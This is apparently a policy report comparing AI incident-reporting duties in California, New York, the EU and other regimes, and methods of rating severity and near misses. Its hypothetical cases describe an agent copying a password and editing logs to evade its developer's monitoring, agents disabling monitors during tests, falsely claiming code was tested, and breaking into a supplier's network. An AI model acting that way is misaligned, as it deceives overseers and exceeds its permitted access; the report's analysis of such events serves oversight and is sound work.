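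A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
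- evade the control of its developer or user.

Large losses alone therefore do not make an event reportable. If a frontier model gives thousands of patients the wrong dose of a drug by mistake, the event may fit none of the three descriptions, even if hundreds of people die. The phrase "single incident" also makes it hard to add up losses from separate events. The law excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

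The law treats physical injury differently in the triggers for stolen weights and loss of control, where the injury does not have to be serious. A broken wrist would be enough if it resulted from the theft or the loss of control. The law doesn't define "loss of control", so the term might cover an agent that ignores one instruction to stop, or only an agent that nobody can shut down.

It is also unclear how much harm a catastrophic risk must cause before it has materialised. If an autonomous cyberattack could have killed hundreds of people but injured only ten, the natural reading is that the risk did not materialise, since the definition requires more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in losses. On that reading, the developer would have to report the ten injuries only if they resulted from stolen weights or loss of control.

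If an agent destroys a company's database and costs it €20 million, California does not require a report, because nobody is injured and the loss is far below $1 billion. The state also does not require a report of the theft of a frontier model's weights until somebody gets hurt. Under the broader reading of the EU Code, signatories would have to report the theft within five days.

### When a model deceives its developer

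The deception trigger is the only part of California's definition that requires no harm. To see how it works, suppose a frontier developer uses its own unreleased agent to maintain its training software. The agent copies the password to a restricted server, then edits the activity log so that the engineers won't notice. Nobody is hurt. The developer might have to report this, but each phrase in the trigger excludes some similar events:

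- "A frontier model" excludes the same behaviour by a model trained with less computing power. The state encourages developers to report incidents with such models but doesn't require it.
- "Uses deceptive techniques" excludes an agent that switches off the log and openly says so. It would presumably also exclude one that deletes the log by accident.
- "Against the frontier developer" excludes an agent that deceives only a customer, for example by falsifying a log that a bank keeps for its own supervision.
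- "To subvert the controls or monitoring of its frontier developer" excludes lies told for other reasons. An agent that falsely claims to have tested some code may only be trying to finish the task.
- "Outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" excludes an experiment in which researchers plant a password and a weak monitor to see whether the agent will cheat.
- "In a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" excludes an agent that hides a small overspend on computing time, unless the episode reveals some much larger danger.

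The trigger specifies the purpose of the deception but doesn't require it to succeed, so a developer that catches the agent editing the log could still have to report it. The law also doesn't define deception. In the EU Code, the European Commission defines it as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others, and one edited log might not qualify. California's law doesn't include that word, so a single act could be enough.

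The exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception of this kind. If researchers want to measure how well an agent can break into computers, and it unexpectedly disables their monitoring and hides the fact, the exclusion does not clearly apply. Schwab and colleagues cite broadly similar cases, disclosed in July 2026, in which agents acted against real systems and people during capability tests. A general safety test for any kind of misbehaviour is harder to classify, and developers could be tempted to describe its purpose broadly afterwards.

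The deception trigger covers only deception of the developer. This matters for agents because customers do much of the day-to-day supervision, and may approve purchases, read the agent's summaries and decide when to stop it. An agent that misled thousands of customers about what it was doing would meet the trigger only if it also deceived its developer, even though California's definition of catastrophic risk includes evading the control of a "user".

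The requirement of increased risk is the hardest to apply because the law doesn't say what to compare the risk with. A developer that had already published evidence that its model sometimes hides its actions could argue that another example shows no increase. The same example might count if the comparison is with a model that doesn't deceive its developer at all. That comparison seems better for a reporting rule, since comparing with the model's past behavior would give developers less to report about models already known to be deceptive.

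Either way, the developer has to connect an event that harmed nobody with a possible disaster involving more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. The deception by the agent that copied a password to a server holding software for designing pathogens might show such a connection, but it probably would not if the server held only the company's holiday calendar. Sidhu and colleagues observe that a clause like this determines whether an event that precedes harm is reportable. The developer has most of the evidence and is the first to decide whether the event qualifies.

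### California's deadlines and confidentiality

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours.

The official form requires only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Developers may amend their reports if they learn more, but the law doesn't require regular updates or a root cause analysis. A state official could therefore learn that an agent deceived its developer without learning much about why.

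Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. This could be useful to a bank or hospital that uses a frontier model, since neither has a duty to report. But an outsider will rarely know whether an injury resulted from stolen weights or whether an agent deceived its developer. The Office must review reports from developers but is not required to review those from the public.

Reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office or the Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. From 1 January 2027, the Office must also produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information. Few companies train models this large, so it may be hard to describe an incident in useful detail without revealing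 which company was involved.

The state may still learn of some events that don't meet the definition. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must send the Office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The agent that edited its log might appear in such a summary even if the developer decided that the edit wasn't a critical safety incident.

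The state also plans to review parts of the law each year. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires the Department of Technology to recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The required review doesn't include the definitions of a critical safety incident or a catastrophic risk, so it could change which companies have to report, but not which events.

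### Whether federal law has replaced the California duty

No federal law had displaced California's reporting duty by early December 2026, although members of Congress had proposed doing so more than once. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections, though the new Congress could bring a federal standard.

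California's Office of Emergency Services can also choose to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's own rules if its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer could then declare that it would follow the federal rule instead, and any breach of it would also violate California law. The federal rule would not have to require developers to send incident reports to California, so the state could stop receiving them directly. Congress has not passed a law that would qualify. Agency guidance could qualify, but it isn't clear whether the Office has designated any.

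### How New York narrowed its definition

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally had a much broader definition of what developers should report. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed to rewrite it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

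The original text, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required large developers to report any "safety incident". This included "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damages, if it came about in certain ways. It also included four kinds of event that needed no harm, provided they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm:

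- a frontier model acting autonomously in a way that no user requested;
- the theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a frontier model.

Sidhu and colleagues describe the earlier version as tied to the thresholds for critical harm. This is accurate about the size of the feared disaster, but it could suggest that the disaster had to happen first, which was not true for the four kinds of event above.

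Autonomous behaviour that no user requested is close to a general description of an agent error. For example, a frontier agent asked to tidy up a company's files might break into a supplier's network instead. The original law could have required a report of that break-in if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if the agent had deceived no one.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced all this with California's four triggers and its definition of catastrophic risk. The break-in would now be reportable only if it caused a qualifying injury or disaster, or if the agent also deceived its developer in the required way. The loss of the broader pre-harm triggers matters more than the definition's lower casualty threshold, which fell from at least 100 to more than 50.

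The original law covered some smaller models trained on a frontier model's output, a technique called distillation, if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. Under the amended law, a distilled model is covered only if its training exceeds the usual threshold of 10^26 operations.

However, New York kept its 72-hour deadline. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened. Legislators secured the shorter deadline and a duty to report when a developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. New York has the same 24-hour limit as California for cases with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

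New York's "reasonable belief" standard could matter most in cases of deception. Engineers might find the edited log quickly but need weeks to establish what the agent was trying to do and whether its behavior demonstrated greater catastrophic risk. In California, the developer could argue that it had not discovered a critical safety incident until that analysis was complete, but New York's 72 hours would begin once the facts supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. A developer covered by both laws will often have to notify New York first.

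Reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and members of the public can submit them too. The reports are exempt from public disclosure. New York can also accept an equivalent federal rule, but unlike California, it requires developers to send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it. The office can write further rules, including on what information developers must provide after an incident, so New York could eventually require the follow-up that California lacks.

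The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original law. All frontier developers must report, but the law specifies a penalty only for large ones that fail to do so. In both states, a fall in the value of a company's shares is not property damage, so it does not count towards the $1 billion.

### Reporting duties in other countries

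Reporting duties for the makers of general-purpose models are rare outside the EU and these two states. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that had no frontier developer of their own, and recorded what their laws, guidance, strategies and bills provided as of July 2026. Of the 105 records on serious incident reporting, 27 were operative provisions that imposed or recommended some form of reporting. The other 78 were cases where the researchers had checked and found no such provision. One jurisdiction can have several records, so these figures can't be read as the share of countries with a duty. The researchers counted ten jurisdictions with no reporting duty of their own, including France and Germany, which rely on EU law.

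Some of the 27 operative provisions are recommendations or plans that nobody can enforce. Schwab and colleagues checked the provisions for an authority to receive the report, an event that triggers it, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Only three provisions had both a deadline and a consequence. Two were in the EU AI Act, and the third was a Brazilian rule that gives public bodies 72 hours to report problems with generative AI in the courts. Article 55(1)(c) was not among them because "without undue delay" is not a fixed period. In this sample, no provider outside the EU had a binding duty to report serious AI incidents.

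Some of the weaker rules have broader triggers for reporting. South Korea's guidelines for the financial sector ask companies to report immediately when an AI incident that could threaten the financial system "has occurred or may occur". This covers danger that hasn't yet caused harm, even if the model hasn't deceived its developer, as California requires. But the guidelines are voluntary and apply to financial companies, not to the developers of the models they use.

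The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found a similar shortage in a separate assessment of 24 countries, fewer than 30% of which had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### The EU, California and New York compared

The table includes Article 73 and New York's original definition for comparison.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Must harm have occurred? | Deadline |
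|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (probably no practical effect before December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems | One of the four harms in Article 3(49) | Yes | 2 days for irreversible infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement; 10 for death; 15 otherwise |
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | One of the same four harms | Yes | "Without undue delay" |
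| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Providers that sign the Code | One of the same four harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, except for a breach on the broader reading | 2 days for irreversible infrastructure disruption; 5 for a breach; 10 for death; 15 otherwise |
| California SB 53, harm triggers | Frontier developers | Death or injury from compromised weights or loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
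| California SB 53, deception trigger | Frontier developers | Deception that subverts the developer's oversight and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act as amended (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | Same four triggers as California | Yes, except for deception | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
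| New York RAISE Act as first signed (since replaced) | Large developers | Critical harm, or one of four kinds of event that show an increased risk of it | No, for the four kinds of event | 72 hours from learning of the incident or reasonable belief |

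## How severity is measured

Most of these triggers depend on how bad the harm was. A rule can set the threshold by describing a kind of harm, by giving a number, or by ranking events on a scale and picking a level. The choice affects how clear the rule is, how fast a company can apply it, and how much room the company has to argue that an event falls below the threshold.

An invented case shows the differences. A small payment company has 3,000 customers, mostly shops and tradespeople, all in Ireland. One Monday morning an engineer asks an AI agent to remove duplicate entries from the customer database, and the agent deletes every record. The company can't process payments until Tuesday morning, when its engineers restore the records from a backup. Nobody outside the company saw the data, and the repairs and lost fees cost €6,000. In a second version there is no backup. The company spends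 six weeks and €140,000 rebuilding the records from invoices and e-mails, and never recovers some of them.

### Descriptions, numbers and scales

The EU AI Act measures severity by describing types of harm. A death is easy to recognise, and a company can't understate it. "Serious harm to property" is much harder to apply, so the European Commission's draft guidance adds tests such as the 5% rule. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) objects that developers can't observe some of the described harms in their own data. To apply the provision on fundamental rights, a developer would have to list the relevant obligations in EU law, decide what would breach each one, and work out what a breach looks like in its records. A developer that doesn't want to report could use any of these steps as an excuse to stop.

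A numeric threshold is quicker to apply, provided that someone has the count, and it leaves less to argue about. But the company usually does the counting, and if the threshold is 10%, a company that can defend an estimate of either 9% or 11% has a reason to choose 9%. The threshold may also be set at the wrong level. Gomez and colleagues point out that California's casualty and damage thresholds leave out real but moderate harm. They regard the EU's financial rules as a workable middle course.

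A severity scale can rate every event, including trivial ones. This helps in the first days after an event, when officials can issue a provisional rating and correct it later. But someone must still decide which level requires a report, and disputes then focus on events close to that level.

### How the EU's financial rules combine numbers

DORA, the EU law on IT failures in finance, requires companies to report "major" incidents. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines the term for 20 types of financial company, and none of its tests depends on whether AI was involved.

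The incident must first affect a critical service. This includes any financial service that requires authorisation, so the payment company's main business qualifies. The incident is then major if an intruder has maliciously gained access to the company's systems in a way that may lead to data losses. Otherwise, it must meet at least two of six thresholds:

| Criterion | Threshold | Records restored after a day | Records lost |
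|---|---|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000; similar tests cover transactions and financial counterparts | Met (100% of clients) | Met |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, likely failure to meet regulatory requirements, or a material loss of clients | Probably met | Met |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime for a service that supports critical functions | Met | Met |
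| Geographical spread | Impact in two or more member states | Not met | Not met |
| Data losses | Any effect on data that harms the company's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements | Probably met | Met |
| Economic impact | Costs and losses above €100,000 | Not met (€6,000) | Met (€140,000) |

The deletion is major in both versions. In the version with the backup, the company's compliance officer could classify it as major by Monday lunchtime, even without knowing whether the backup will work, because every client is affected and the service has been down for more than two hours.

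The European Commission requires a combination of criteria because it considers them interdependent. As a result, some large losses don't count as major incidents. Suppose an agent at a big bank sends €5 million to the wrong account, and staff fix the error within the hour. If the bank is liable for the money, the incident meets the economic threshold, but it may meet no other threshold because only one ordinary client in one country is affected. In that case, the incident becomes major if a newspaper reports it, because media coverage alone meets the reputation threshold.

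The client threshold is relative, to suit companies of different sizes. At the payment company, 301 affected clients would be enough to meet it. At a bank with four million clients, 10% would be 400,000, so the fixed limit of 100,000 applies first. Deleting the same 3,000 records there would fall far below both figures. This makes sense for a financial supervisor, who worries about whether a company can keep operating. It makes less sense as a measure of harm to customers, because an affected customer is no better off at a larger bank.

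The economic criterion has a similar bias. It counts only the financial company's own losses, including staff costs, compensation, lost revenue and legal advice. Companies must count these without subtracting any money they recover, so an insurance payout can't bring a loss back under €100,000. If each of the 3,000 shops lost €200 in sales that Monday, the total would be €600,000, but none of it would count unless the payment company compensated them.

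### Graded scales for AI harm

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has done much of the early work on grading AI harm. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, list seven severity factors that a mandatory report should cover:

- remediability, or whether the people affected can return to a situation at least as good as before;
- the level of severity, or how acutely the harm affected them;
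- distribution, or whether it fell disproportionately on one person or group;
- the size of the exposed population;
- duration;
- optionality, or whether people could challenge, correct or opt out of the system's output;
- frequency, or how often the people affected experience the harm.

The backup of the deleted records changes remediability and duration but not the number of people exposed. Optionality is low either way, because the shops had no say in what the agent did. Dixon and Frase don't combine the factors into a score, and they say a severity rating needs further work.

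The MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* does assign ratings. It uses a language model to grade each entry in the AI Incident Database on five levels in each of 13 categories of harm. MIT FutureTech, a research group, gave experts an earlier version with ten categories when it asked them to forecast harm from AI. Part of that version looks like this:

| Level | Physical harm | Property damage or financial loss | Privacy |
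|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data, up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data, up to 1 million people |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people |
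| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion and above | Global loss of privacy |

The deletion is negligible with the backup and minor without it, because the company then loses €140,000. It would still be minor if the company lost five times as much and closed. The labels suit a scale that has to extend to the end of humanity, but they would mislead as a reporting threshold. An agent that causes someone to lose a leg has done "minor" harm on this scale, while one night in hospital is serious under the EU's draft guidance. The money bands also have a gap, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level.

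*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) estimates from spot checks that the tracker's ratings might differ from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. These differences were more common in categories that depend on wording than in those with numbers. MIT now reports that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. But one level on the money scale is a factor of a hundred, so ordinary disagreement could decide whether a company has to report.

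The levels also can't be added up. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) treats the tracker's ratings as ordinal, so Level 3 is worse than Level 2 by an unknown amount. Mylius doesn't claim that Level 3 for privacy is as bad as Level 3 for physical harm. Yet MIT FutureTech told its experts to use the highest level when an event might cause several kinds of harm, which assumes that the levels are roughly comparable across categories. Under this rule, moderate harm in four categories ranks no higher than moderate harm in one.

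### What the nuclear scale does about potential harm

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) has existed since 1990. Its user's manual, the International Atomic Energy Agency's *INES* (2009), sets out seven levels. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and Levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one before. A single death from radiation is Level 4, and Chernobyl was Level 7.

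Officials rate each event in three areas and use the highest result. The first is the effect on people and the environment. The second is damage to radiological barriers and controls inside a major facility. The third, "defence in depth", covers events in which safety measures failed but nothing worse happened. The IAEA included this area because most events have no actual consequences, and without it they would all be rated zero.

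The rating for defence in depth depends on how bad the accident could have been and how many safeguards were left. It can't go above Level 3, and the limit is lower where even the worst possible accident would be small. The IAEA's *INES* leaflet gives the example of a 1989 fire that disabled safety systems at the Vandellós power station in Spain. The fire, which the agency calls a "near accident", was rated Level 3.

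The AI scales treat near misses more crudely. The MIT tracker grades the harm described in the reports. An earlier scale on the AI Incident Database puts harm that "nearly" occurred on the same level as harm that did. On that scale, the deletion of the restored records could be rated negligible, because the company easily remedied it, or moderate, because it nearly had a material effect on the company's finances. A cap like the IAEA's seems better than either approach, because it gives a dangerous failure some weight without ranking it as high as a disaster.

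This method would be hard to copy for agents, though. Nuclear engineers know what a reactor contains and which barriers surround it, but an agent's worst case depends on what the deployer has connected it to. The agent that deleted the payment company's records might elsewhere be tidying a bakery's mailing list or a hospital's prescriptions, so the provider couldn't work out the cap alone.

For the manual's accident levels, officials measure the radioactive material released rather than the doses people received, because a prompt evacuation can keep doses low after a very serious release. By the same reasoning, officials could rate a large deletion by the number of records destroyed rather than the number still missing after a successful recovery from backup. For smaller events, the IAEA uses the doses received and the number of people exposed, and the payment company's Monday incident would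 belong in this group.

The IAEA describes the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) as a communication tool and leaves each country to set its own reporting requirements. It does encourage countries to share events rated Level 2 or higher, within 24 hours if possible. INES excludes malicious acts, which would be hard for an AI scale to do because attackers can use prompt injection to cause an agent's error.

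Even as a way of informing the public, the scale has had problems because it stops at Level 7. When the Fukushima accident moved up to that level, Understanding Uncertainty, a website by Cambridge statisticians, noted the consternation that it now shared Chernobyl's rating. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, discusses a continuous scale as an alternative and compares the change to seismologists' move from the Mercalli scale to Richter's. But a continuous scale needs a unit of measurement. Nuclear officials can convert a release into an equivalent quantity of iodine-131, while AI harm has no such unit.

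### The deleted records on every scale

The agent in the EU row is assumed to run on a general-purpose model with systemic risk, since a database assistant isn't a high-risk system.

| Measure | Restored from backup after a day | No backup |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, serious incident | No | Unclear, because the records may not count as property |
| California SB 53 (and New York from January 2027) | No | No |
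| DORA | Major | Major |
| OECD terms | Incident | Incident, or serious incident |
| Earlier scale on the AI Incident Database | Negligible, or moderate as near-harm | Moderate |
| MIT FutureTech's scale | Negligible | Minor |
| INES's method, by analogy | Low, for a brief disruption and failed safeguards | Higher, for an actual loss |

The result is the same with or without the backup under only two rules, California's and DORA's, which have the firmest numerical thresholds. California's are too high for the backup to make a difference, and DORA's are low enough for a small company to exceed them within hours.

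Most other severity ratings depend partly on the rater's judgment. In the OECD's reporting template, Perset and colleagues require a severity rating, with options from "hazard" to "disaster", but make quantifying the harm optional. The form would therefore accept "incident" from the payment company and "serious incident" from one of its angry customers.

### Whether it matters that the records came back

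Laws differ on whether harm must be irreversible to count. Under the EU AI Act, disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is irreversible. Under DORA, data can be unavailable temporarily or permanently, as long as the effect on the business is severe enough.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what has to be reversible. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four layers: containing the event, regaining control, restoring the technical state, and restoring the state of society. At the payment company, engineers stop the agent within minutes, withdraw its access and restore the data from a backup by Tuesday. Restoring the state of society is less certain even with the data restored, because a shopkeeper who couldn't pay a supplier on Monday may have lost that supplier.

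Reversibility can reasonably lower a severity rating, since a day without records is much less bad than losing them permanently. Requiring permanent loss before an incident is reportable is riskier. A company may not know for weeks whether it can recover everything, and until then it has a reason to be optimistic. The backup also reflects the payment company's practices more than the agent's behavior, since the agent made the same error in both versions. If only permanent losses counted, only customers with poor backups would tell the authority that the agent was deleting databases.

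### Who is harmed

Suppose the payment company pays out disability benefits for a local council, and its 3,000 customers are the people who receive them. A day without money would then be much more serious for some of them, but the client count and the €6,000 loss under DORA would be the same. DORA does give special weight to "relevant" clients, but relevance depends on a client's importance to the company's business or to the market. A supermarket chain might qualify on that basis, but needing the money to buy food wouldn't make someone a relevant client.

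Judging severity by a description of the harm takes vulnerability into account more naturally than judging it by the amount lost. If one of the recipients can't buy insulin and spends the night in hospital, that is serious harm to health under the EU's draft guidance, however little money was involved. But vulnerability counts only once it has led to an injury.

Incident databases record who was affected separately from how severe the harm was. Annotators for the AI Incident Database note whether a minor was involved, and the OECD's template lists children and workers among the affected groups. An authority could use these fields to decide which reports to read first, but they don't make an event reportable.

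Officials can raise an INES rating by one level for additional factors, such as a fault that affects several safeguards at once or a poor safety culture. A scale for AI could similarly add a level when an error affects children, patients or people who depend on the service for basic needs. The deployer would have to make this judgment, because the provider of a database agent, for example, won't know whose records the agent deleted.

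### Losses that aren't quite property

DORA has a separate criterion for data, so a firm doesn't have to put a price on a customer database. The criterion covers data that is unavailable, altered without authorisation or disclosed to the wrong party, or whose source is no longer trustworthy. Severity depends on the effect on the business. If an agent quietly changed 200 of the account numbers, the error could therefore meet the threshold even though nothing was deleted.

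Money sent to the wrong person is easier to measure, but it can be hard to classify. MIT FutureTech has a category for financial loss alongside property damage. It is unclear whether such losses count under the AI Act's fourth kind of harm. Adding "or financial loss" to that provision would settle the question, though someone would then have to set a minimum amount.

OECD staff acknowledge that reputational harm is harder to quantify than money or the number of people affected. Dixon and Frase list it as a separate type of harm that can affect both organisations and individuals, but none of the MIT tracker's 13 categories is specifically about it. DORA relies on visible signs such as press coverage and repeated complaints. These are easy to check, but they measure attention as much as damage, and a company that keeps an incident quiet is less likely to meet the threshold. The criterion also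 covers only the financial company's reputation. If a bank's agent wrongly tells a customer's employer that she is under investigation for fraud, the harm to her reputation doesn't count under this criterion, even if she loses her job.

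## Whether near misses should count

Most of these measures rate harm people have already suffered, so an agent's error scores little or nothing if someone catches it in time, even though the same error might empty an account the following week. Whether an authority should be told about the caught error depends first on how "near miss" is defined, and people use the term loosely.

### Three wrong payments

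A near miss is an event in which something went wrong and only a safeguard, a person or luck prevented harm. A flaw that an engineer finds by reading the code therefore doesn't qualify. Wei and Heim define a near miss more loosely, as an event that "could have" caused harm but did not. This covers far more events, since almost any error could cause harm in some circumstances.

Suppose an AI agent pays a building firm's suppliers. It confuses two companies with similar names and orders a payment of €18,000 to the wrong one, which is about to go out of business and would probably never return the money. The firm loses nothing, for one of three reasons:

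| What stops the payment | Would it stop the same mistake next time? | What the firm can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The payment software refuses any order above €10,000 | Yes, but only above €10,000 | The agent confuses suppliers, and the limit works |
| There is no limit, but a clerk recognises the mistake and cancels the order | Perhaps, if the clerk is paying attention | The agent confuses suppliers, and only a person noticed |
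| There is no limit and no clerk, but the recipient has already closed its account | Almost certainly not | The agent confuses suppliers, and nothing the firm had set up would have stopped it |

All three events meet the definition. The payment to the closed account should worry the firm most, because only luck stopped it. The firm may also be least likely to investigate that event, since a returned payment looks like routine bank business.

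### When a safeguard works as designed

The payment limit is the hardest of the three to classify. Nobody calls every stop at a red light a near miss, and the building firm could say the same about its limit, which exists so that the agent's mistakes don't cost anything. If the agent runs into the limit 40 times a week, counting every refusal would produce about 2,000 near misses a year, most of little interest. The AI Incident Database usually leaves out errors that a system's own safeguards stop. But ignoring every refusal could hide something important, such as an attacker steering the agent towards ever larger payments.

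Whether a blocked error is a near miss depends partly on whether the firm expected to rely on the safeguard that stopped it, and on what other safeguards stood behind it. If a clerk would have reviewed the €18,000 payment anyway, the refusal looks like normal operation. If the agent had skipped an earlier step of matching the recipient to an invoice, and no clerk was going to review the payment, the refusal is a near miss because only a single setting prevented the loss. Nuclear officials reason similarly when they rate an event by the number of safeguards left.

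The same test works for people. If a clerk's job is to approve or reject each of the agent's proposals, a rejection is part of that job and not a near miss. If she notices a mistaken payment by chance while looking for something else, the firm has had a near miss. The drawback is that only the deployer can make this judgment. The agent's provider might see the payment order and the refusal, but it won't know who was going to check the payment afterwards.

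The framework that Gomez and colleagues propose for escalating incidents internationally adds a further condition, that a near miss matters if it reveals a failure that could affect other systems or countries. They tested the framework on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes. The researchers obtained about 35,000 e-mail addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, the digital keys that let software log in. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at 2 to 3 on a five-level scale and the potential harm at 4 to 5. Under their framework, the event counted as an alert, one step below full escalation.

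Moltbook also shows why Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between an incident and a near miss as an open problem. One event can be an incident for one kind of harm and a near miss for another. Strangers saw the e-mail addresses, a small harm to privacy, but nobody is known to have used the tokens to do the much larger harm they made possible.

### What EU law does with harm that didn't happen

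EU medical device law makes some near misses reportable. The *Medical Devices* page of HALMED, Croatia's medicines agency, reproduces the definition of a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead" to death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. Article 87 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* requires manufacturers to report any serious incident except expected side effects, which fall under a separate system of trend reporting.

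"Might have led" covers a danger that has passed. For example, an infusion pump runs at ten times the set rate until a nurse unplugs it, and the patient is fine. "Might lead" covers a danger that remains, as when the patient has received the overdose and doctors don't yet know what it will do. Both apply only if there was an incident, such as a malfunction, misleading information from the manufacturer, or a user error that the device's ergonomics made more likely. If a nurse types the wrong dose into a well-designed pump and corrects it, the manufacturer doesn't have to report it.

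Some AI systems are medical devices, so their manufacturers already have a duty to report near misses. If software that reads scans malfunctions and misses a tumour that a radiologist then spots, the manufacturer may have to report the error because it might have led to a serious deterioration in the patient's health. If an agent that dispatches ambulances, and isn't a medical device, ranks a stroke as a minor complaint and a human dispatcher corrects the ranking in time, the AI Act doesn't require a report, although the two errors are about equally dangerous.

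The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have treated near misses like incidents that caused harm. It defined a serious incident as one that "leads, might have led or might lead" to death, to serious damage to health, property or the environment, or to serious disruption of critical infrastructure. This definition closely resembles the wording for medical devices.

The Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, removed the conditional words. Its version covers only an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" harm (Council of the European Union, 2022). Ministers adopted this position unanimously on 6 December 2022 (Council of the European Union, 2023). Parliament kept the conditional words in the position it confirmed on 14 June 2023, but the final Article 3(49) follows the Council's version.

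The reason for the change is unclear, and the Council's recital on incident reporting doesn't explain it. One possibility is that the definition had grown too broad to keep the conditional words. The Council's first compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added malfunctions and breaches of fundamental rights obligations to the definition. If the conditional words had stayed, a provider of CV-screening software might have had to report almost any malfunction, since so many might lead to discrimination. However, Parliament also added malfunctions and breaches of fundamental rights, and it kept the conditional words.

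Governments may also have worried about getting too many reports. The European Commission made that argument in draft guidance, but only in 2025 and only about fundamental rights, so it is weak evidence of what ministers were thinking in 2022.

The institutions didn't have fixed positions on unrealised harm either. They took the opposite sides in the negotiations on NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. The Council wanted companies to report incidents that could cause severe harm, and Parliament wanted to limit the duty to actual harm.

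The Council largely prevailed there too. NIS2 requires companies in important sectors to report an incident that has caused or is "capable of causing" severe disruption. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *NIS2 Notification guide* (2025) quotes the Belgian law as "likely to cause", which seems to be a stricter test.

NIS2 has a separate category for near misses. Its definition, reproduced in Fraunhofer's *Near Miss*, covers an event that could have compromised data or services but "was successfully prevented from materialising or that did not materialise". The payments that the limit and the clerk stopped would fit the first phrase, and the payment to the closed account would fit the second. The comparison is only an analogy, because confusing two suppliers isn't normally a cybersecurity event.

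In practice, the NIS2 boundary between an incident and a near miss depends on how far the event got. If an intruder installs ransomware on a hospital's network and engineers remove it before it locks any files, the intruder has already compromised the network, so the event is an incident. The hospital must report it if it could have caused severe disruption. If the e-mail filter blocks the ransomware on arrival, the event is a near miss because it compromised nothing. A company can usually tell which of these happened without guessing what would have followed. A similar rule for agents could count an event as an incident if the agent completed a forbidden action, such as deleting a database, even if a backup later restored the data.

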